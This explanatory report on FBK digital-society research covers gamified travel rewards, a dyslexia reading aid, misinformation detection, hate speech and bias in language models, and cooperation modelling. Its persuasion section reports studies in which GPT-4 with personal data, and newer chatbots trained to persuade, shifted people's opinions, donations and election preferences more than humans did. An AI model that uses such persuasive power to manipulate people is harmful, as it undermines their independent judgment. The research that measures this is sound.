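An old objection to rewards is that they can weaken the motivation people already have. Someone who cycles for pleasure may start to cycle for the prizes, then cycle less when the prizes stop. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect.

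Bassanelli and colleagues reply with evidence from Ferrara. The 54 players who named either the rewards or the idea of the campaign as their favourite part averaged 4.3 out of 5 for intrinsic motivation and 3.5 for motivation by rewards. In a larger group, those with the least sustainable habits before the campaign tended to be more motivated by rewards, though the link was weak. The researchers take this as a sign that the game attracts people who need encouragement without weakening the motivation of those who already travel sustainably.

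This is reassuring about how players felt at the end of the campaign, but overjustification would show up after the rewards stopped. The same study also gives the objection some support. In its statistical model, players' reported behaviour change was strongly linked to motivation by rewards but not significantly linked to intrinsic motivation. If the prizes caused the change, it may not last without them. The Lecco study cites a similar warning from research on another app, Cyclers, in which small payments increased cycling to work but game elements alone had no significant effect. Local sponsors supplied Ferrara's prizes, so a permanent scheme would need continuing sponsorship.

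Another worry is that organisers decide which behaviour deserves a reward and then steer people towards it. Players can refuse to join and can choose which trips to track, so this is milder than a charge or a ban. But they do not set the campaign's goals. Points can also have side effects, such as needless bus rides to climb the rankings, so the Ferrara campaign limited the trips and kilometres that counted each day. Players could also help write the rules. For instance, a class might decide how to treat a student whose village has no bus.

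### A reading aid that adapts to the child

Gary, a reading aid for children with dyslexia, adapts to the user's behaviour instead of trying to change it. Ordinary text-to-speech software reads at a set pace, so a child who loses their place hears one word while looking at another. Gary tracks the child's eyes and adjusts the pace of the voice so that the child hears each word while looking at it.

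*Attention-driven read-aloud technology increases reading comprehension in children with reading disabilities* (Schiavo, Mana and colleagues, 2021) describes a controlled experiment that tested Gary with 40 children. Twenty were aged 8 to 10 and had a diagnosis of dyslexia, and the other 20 were typical readers. FBK reports that the children with dyslexia scored on average 24 per cent higher on a standardised reading comprehension test with Gary than with a traditional speech synthesis tool.

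Comparing Gary with ordinary text-to-speech strengthens the design because it helps separate the benefit of following the child's gaze from the benefit of hearing the text. The nine children who read least accurately tended to gain most, but nine is too few to be confident about that pattern. The result also covers only how well children understood text with Gary's help, so it doesn't show whether using it for a year would make them better readers without it.

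Schiavo and co-author Massimo Zancanaro belonged to the i3 unit, which has since left DigiS. The paper appeared in February 2021, a month after DigiS opened, so FBK's earlier computing centre must have done most of the work on the experiment.

### What people can decide in newer projects

In Bologna, the TALEA project combines data with citizen participation to create climate shelters, where people can escape the heat, according to FBK. Temperature data can show which streets are hottest, but residents may know where older people wait for a bus without shade. They can contribute that knowledge to the design, though the city still controls what happens on public land. The Digital Commons Lab's "Stress-in-bici" map, which FBK presented in September 2026, uses OpenStreetMap data to rate how stressful roads are for cyclists. Anyone can edit OpenStreetMap, so a resident who notices that a cycle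 lane is missing from it can add the lane.

SMART ERA is a €6.5 million European project that aims to revive rural areas that are losing population. In September 2025, FBK researchers released resources to help these communities tackle local problems through participatory digital projects. In principle, a village could use them to decide whether to work first on transport or on access to a doctor, though it would still need money and staff to carry out the decision.

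The New Generation AI project, which ended in May 2025, worked with upper secondary school teachers on educational materials about AI. It aimed to build a lasting community of teachers who share their practice and to help people use new technology critically. The teachers decided how to teach about AI, not how developers should build it.

At FBK's April 2026 workshop, Giulia Deppieri presented a co-design framework for AI compliance that involves different stakeholders from the earliest design stages. The AI Ethics Canvas, by contrast, is mainly for officials and developers. If the framework's stakeholders included people who claim a benefit, they could tell developers what they would need to know to challenge a refusal. They could influence how a system meets a legal requirement but could not remove the requirement.

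## What has it found about AI, persuasion and misinformation?

Riccardo Gallotti's unit at DigiS, CHuB, studies attempts to change people's opinions with arguments. Its best-known result comes from an experiment with GPT-4, a large language model that the American company OpenAI released in 2023. Gallotti was the only FBK researcher among the four who ran the experiment, and the others worked at the Swiss university EPFL and at Princeton University.

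### The debate experiment

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could persuade people in a live written debate (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). They preregistered the trial, recording their plan before collecting data, and recruited 900 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

The researchers varied three things: whether the opponent was GPT-4 or another participant, whether the opponent received six facts about the person (gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation), and whether the topic was one on which people tend to have weak, moderate or strong opinions. An earlier report on the trial, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives keeping the penny in circulation as an example of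 a weak-opinion topic and considering race in college admissions as a strong-opinion one. The team held 50 debates in each of the 12 combinations.

Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition, such as making students wear school uniforms, from 1 to 5. The software then assigned them a side at random. They had four minutes to present their case, three to answer their opponent and three to conclude. Afterwards they rated the proposition again and guessed whether they had debated a human or an AI.

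To measure persuasion, the researchers reversed the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a view closer to the opponent's side. For example, if a participant has to argue for uniforms and her agreement falls from 4 to 3, subtracting each rating from 6 gives 2 before the debate and 3 after it, a one-point move towards her opponent.

### How much more persuasive was GPT-4?

The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal data about the participant. It shows the change in the odds that the participant ended the debate closer to the opponent's side, adjusted for the participant's initial view.

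| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first result is statistically significant. If each person who debated GPT-4 with personal data is compared with each person who debated an ordinary human opponent, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of pairs, leaving out ties, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 72%. Dividing 64.4 by the remaining 35.6 gives odds of about 1.81 to 1, which is 81% higher than the even odds expected if the two were equally persuasive.

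The average difference was only 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Part of it arose because participants facing the other three kinds of opponent tended to move further towards the side they had been told to argue. The 64.4% figure therefore does not mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of that share of the people it debated.

The trial shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than the human debaters, but not that the data was the reason. The paper originally concluded that the data gave GPT-4 its advantage, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error in the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the data. The corrected difference is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, and is not statistically significant.

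FBK's announcement of the results, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) now more persuasive than humans in debates?* (2025), makes broader claims than the evidence supports. It says ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can produce highly persuasive arguments, although the trial tested only GPT-4. It reports that GPT-4 beat humans "even when provided with only minimal personal information", but omits that without this information the model had no statistically significant advantage. It does mention that participants were paid and knew they were in an experiment.

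The setting was also artificial. Participants earned about $3 for a short, anonymous debate with fixed stages, and they rated their opinions immediately afterwards, so the trial did not measure whether any change lasted. Human opponents had little time to work out how to use the personal data. They may also have argued badly for positions they did not hold, though GPT-4 with personal data still did better when Salvi and colleagues counted only human opponents who agreed with their assigned side. About three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, so its advantage did not depend on passing as human.

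### Larger trials and newer models

GPT-4 is several generations old, and much larger trials have since tested whether personalisation matters. Three experiments in 2025 covered 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training increased the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and different prompts by as much as 27%. Personalisation and larger models had smaller effects. Chatbots trained to be persuasive may therefore be a greater threat than chatbots that have a profile of each voter.

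In experiments published in June 2026, leading AI systems newer than GPT-4 also out-persuaded expert humans in conversation. They were nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real money for Save the Children. These results answer two doubts about the GPT-4 trial, whose human debaters were not experts and whose participants only had to change a rating. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites preregistered experiments in which conversations with an AI advocate shifted preferences between election candidates by more than video advertisements usually do.

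### How AI4TRUST looks for misinformation

AI also makes false and misleading material easier to produce, while checking it remains slow. AI4TRUST, a European project that FBK coordinated and Gallotti led, built software to help fact-checkers keep up. The project ran from January 2023 to February 2026 and had 17 partner organisations in 11 countries.

The project produced a Toolbox for analysing single items and a Monitoring Dashboard that continuously collects posts and news. For example, a Telegram channel might post an Italian video claiming that a town's tap water is poisoned. Speech recognition transcribes the soundtrack. One tool checks the transcript for signs of manipulation, and another searches for fact-checks of the same claim in other languages. Other tools test whether the voice or video is fake and whether an image matches the claim made about it.

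The dashboard's warning system combines the results of six tools into a risk category and shows which results contributed most. A fact-checker then examines the item and decides what to do. The Global Disinformation Index, a project partner, says in *Very Large Online Platforms decide what counts as systemic risk research* (2026) that it built the scoring system and trained it on examples that fact-checkers had labelled. FBK announced in 2023 that the project would analyse text, audio and video in seven languages, and the final text and speech tools cover eight.

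The project's final report to the European Union, which CORDIS summarises, gives separate test results for the tools:

| Task | Result | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 39 signals of disinformation in text | F1 score of about 56% | F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real signals found |
| Detecting fake audio | Equal error rate of 0.78% | The tool misses 0.78% of fakes when set to flag 0.78% of genuine recordings by mistake |
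| Detecting fake video | AUC of 90.5 | A random fake gets a higher score than a random genuine video about 90.5% of the time |
| Detecting sensational images | 89.4% accuracy | The tool classified 89.4% of 9,576 images correctly |

The text result is by far the weakest. If a tool with an F1 score of 56% raised false alarms as often as it missed real signals, 44 of every 100 flags would be wrong and it would miss 44 of every 100 real signals. The audio result is excellent, but it comes from a standard set of test recordings, and new voice generators may be harder to detect. The summary doesn't include an error rate for the combined warning system, the figure that matters most to someone using the dashboard.

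In three rounds of evaluation, 206 journalists, fact-checkers, policy experts and students tried the platform, and the developers revised its requirements in response. This is evidence that the project listened to its users, but not that the platform helped fact-checkers find more false claims or work faster. The developers were still working towards a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that people can use for real work. The European Commission had not yet completed its final review in February 2026, according to FBK's *AI4TRUST in Brussels* (2026).

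The dashboard also has large gaps in its coverage. It collects from YouTube, Telegram, Bluesky and news sites, but X and Meta refused access to their data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to platform data for studying systemic risks, but X rejected a formal request under the act, saying the project went beyond such research. Meta objected that a detection tool built on its data would be a derivative work, which its terms forbid. The Global Disinformation Index argues that platforms are in effect deciding for themselves what counts as research on systemic risk.

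### When a flag is wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when misinformation is rare. Suppose 100 posts in 10,000 are misleading and a tool classifies 90% of both misleading and honest posts correctly. It flags 90 misleading posts but also 990 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about 92% of its flags are wrong. If a platform automatically hid every flagged post, it would mostly hide lawful speech, probably including satire and unpopular opinions.

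AI4TRUST's main safeguard is that its system sends posts to a person instead of removing them. The system also explains each score, which helps that person challenge it. The developers built in privacy requirements from the start. Even with these measures, a busy fact-checker may trust a high score too readily, and nobody reviews the posts the system misses.

The risk would also grow if platforms used the scores directly. Global Disinformation Index proposes that the EU make large platforms compatible with approved outside detection systems. That would help researchers monitor the platforms, but it could also make it easier for platforms to use warnings meant for fact-checkers to decide what the public sees.

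Misinformation is also hard to detect because expert opinion changes. *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (Alvarez-Zuzek, Bascur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of COVID-19's origins. Early in the pandemic, people were actively discouraged from discussing a possible laboratory origin, but the World Health Organization later investigated the idea. A detector trained on the early consensus could have flagged a legitimate question as misinformation.

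### Do people who share misinformation reject science?

That study was part of UnMiSSeD, a project by FBK, Leiden University and the University of Geneva with funding from the European Media and Information Fund. The researchers analysed 407.9 million tweets about COVID-19 from January 2020 to March 2023. They labelled each link by the reliability of its website and used the Altmetric database to find tweets that mentioned scientific publications. "Unreliable" websites included conspiracy and fake news sites, but also satire, clickbait and partisan political media.

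The main finding is that many people shared both scientific publications and unreliable sources. Of the users who shared a scientific publication, 44.9% also shared an unreliable source. Of those who shared an unreliable source, 14.6% also shared science, compared with 11.7% of those who shared a reliable one. People who posted links to conspiracy sites were the most likely to share science, at 35%. This is evidence against the "deficit model", which holds that people believe misinformation because they have had too little contact with science.

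FBK's *What a 400-Million-Tweet study revealed about the “War on Science”* (2025) draws a different conclusion from slightly different figures (46.09% and 19.64%), describing the people who share unreliable sources as "far more insular" than those who share science. But both percentages are based on the same people, the roughly 540,000 users who shared both. They make up 45% of the 1.2 million who shared science and about 14% of the 3.8 million who shared unreliable sources. The second percentage is lower because the second group is about three times as large.

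The overlap may also partly reflect how much people tweet. Someone who posts 5,000 links is more likely to share at least one of each kind than someone who posts five. A link to an unreliable website may also lead to a true story, or the user may have shared it to criticise it.

About 90% of the people who shared a *BMJ* article on data integrity in Pfizer's vaccine trial had also shared unreliable sources, yet 94% of those people had shared reliable ones too. Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues stress that such publications are not necessarily wrong, and that people may be misinterpreting them. A fact-checking tool that only checks whether a source is genuine would miss misinformation that comes from misreading a genuine source.

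The study also found a higher ratio of scientific to untrustworthy content in countries where scientists posted more. Gallotti said in FBK's summary that small numbers of scientists can "reshape a country's information landscape". The evidence for this is weak, because scientists' own posts count towards the total. Of the 3,669 posts compared in Panama, 16 scientists shared 535 that linked to science and 6 that linked to untrustworthy sources. They added scientific content, but the data does not show that they changed what anyone else shared.

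### Hate speech and biased language models

Sara Tonelli's Digital Humanities unit faces a similar problem with data, because researchers have trained most hate speech detectors on posts from Twitter, which no longer gives them easy access. For *MuLTa-Telegram*, Leonardelli, Casula and colleagues collected 2,002 Italian and 1,934 Polish messages from Telegram, where moderation is lighter. Native speakers labelled 20.5% of the Italian messages and 12.9% of the Polish ones as hateful. These figures don't measure how common hate is on Telegram, because the team started from channels known for hate or disinformation and chose three quarters of the messages by keywords.

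Detectors trained on older data from other platforms did poorly on the Telegram messages. The models that did best were also trained to identify the group a message attacked, though they were much less reliable at that task. Human annotators' agreement was 0.68 for Italian and only 0.41 for Polish, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their disagreement limits how consistent a detector trained on their labels can be, and it means that human review does not remove every doubt about a flag.

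The unit has also studied bias in language models. Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025), in *Job Unfair*, gave nine models unfinished sentences about jobs in English and Italian and analysed 4,500 of the completions by hand. The models reproduced gender stereotypes, even when their developers had trained them to avoid harmful output. They also handled gender-neutral wording poorly, especially in Italian. An office that uses such a model to draft a job advertisement could repeat the bias without noticing, which matters for the centre's public-sector work.

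The starting list of Telegram channels came from Hatedemics, a European project that helps fact-checkers and charities answer hate speech and disinformation. Marco Guerini coordinated the project, which began in April 2024, around the time his unit left DigiS. FBK's *HATEDEMICS wraps up, opening new paths against hate and disinformation* (2026) places the unit in the Center for Augmented Intelligence, so DigiS should not be credited with running the project.

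Its successor, ECLIPSE, belongs to both centres. FBK's *ECLIPSE* (2025) lists Gallotti's and Marconi's units and the Project Management Group from DigiS alongside Guerini's unit. It names Serena Bressan as FBK's coordinator, while the 2026 announcement names Guerini. The three-year project started in autumn 2025 and will test tools and training in seven countries, with police forces among its partners. It is committed to respecting freedom of expression and privacy, but how it will do so remains to be shown in the pilots.

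### Can a model predict when people cooperate?

Gallotti's unit also studies how people influence one another through their actions. In AI@TN, a Province-funded project, it worked with Bruno Lepri's MobS, now in the Center for Augmented Intelligence, to model cooperation. *Predicting human cooperation* (Alvarez-Zuzek, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) used data from an earlier experiment in which 169 people repeatedly played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game where selfish choices can leave everyone worse off.

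In a group of eight, a player who cooperates earns 7 points for every cooperator, including themselves. A player who defects earns 10 points for every other player who cooperates. If five others cooperate, cooperating earns 42 points and defecting earns 50, so defecting is tempting. But each player earns 56 if everyone cooperates and nothing if everyone defects.

The researchers adapted the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches the threshold for one of two choices. Their version lets a player's caution and leanings change depending on earlier rounds. They fitted it to the first 47 rounds, and it closely predicted how quickly and how often the same people would cooperate or defect in a later phase of 58 rounds.

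They then used the model to simulate changes to the game. Moving a player to new groups raised the final rate of cooperation from about 20% to 35%, and short time limits also increased it. Punishing defection worked slightly better than rewarding cooperation. FBK's *What a Brain-Simulating Model Revealed About the Hidden Rules of Human Cooperation* (2025) summarises this last result as "The Stick is Mightier Than the Carrot" and suggests that it may be relevant to the choice between carbon taxes and green subsidies. But no new people played under the changed rules, and the original players were all aged 18 to 26, so a government making that choice would need evidence from people who face such a tax or subsidy.
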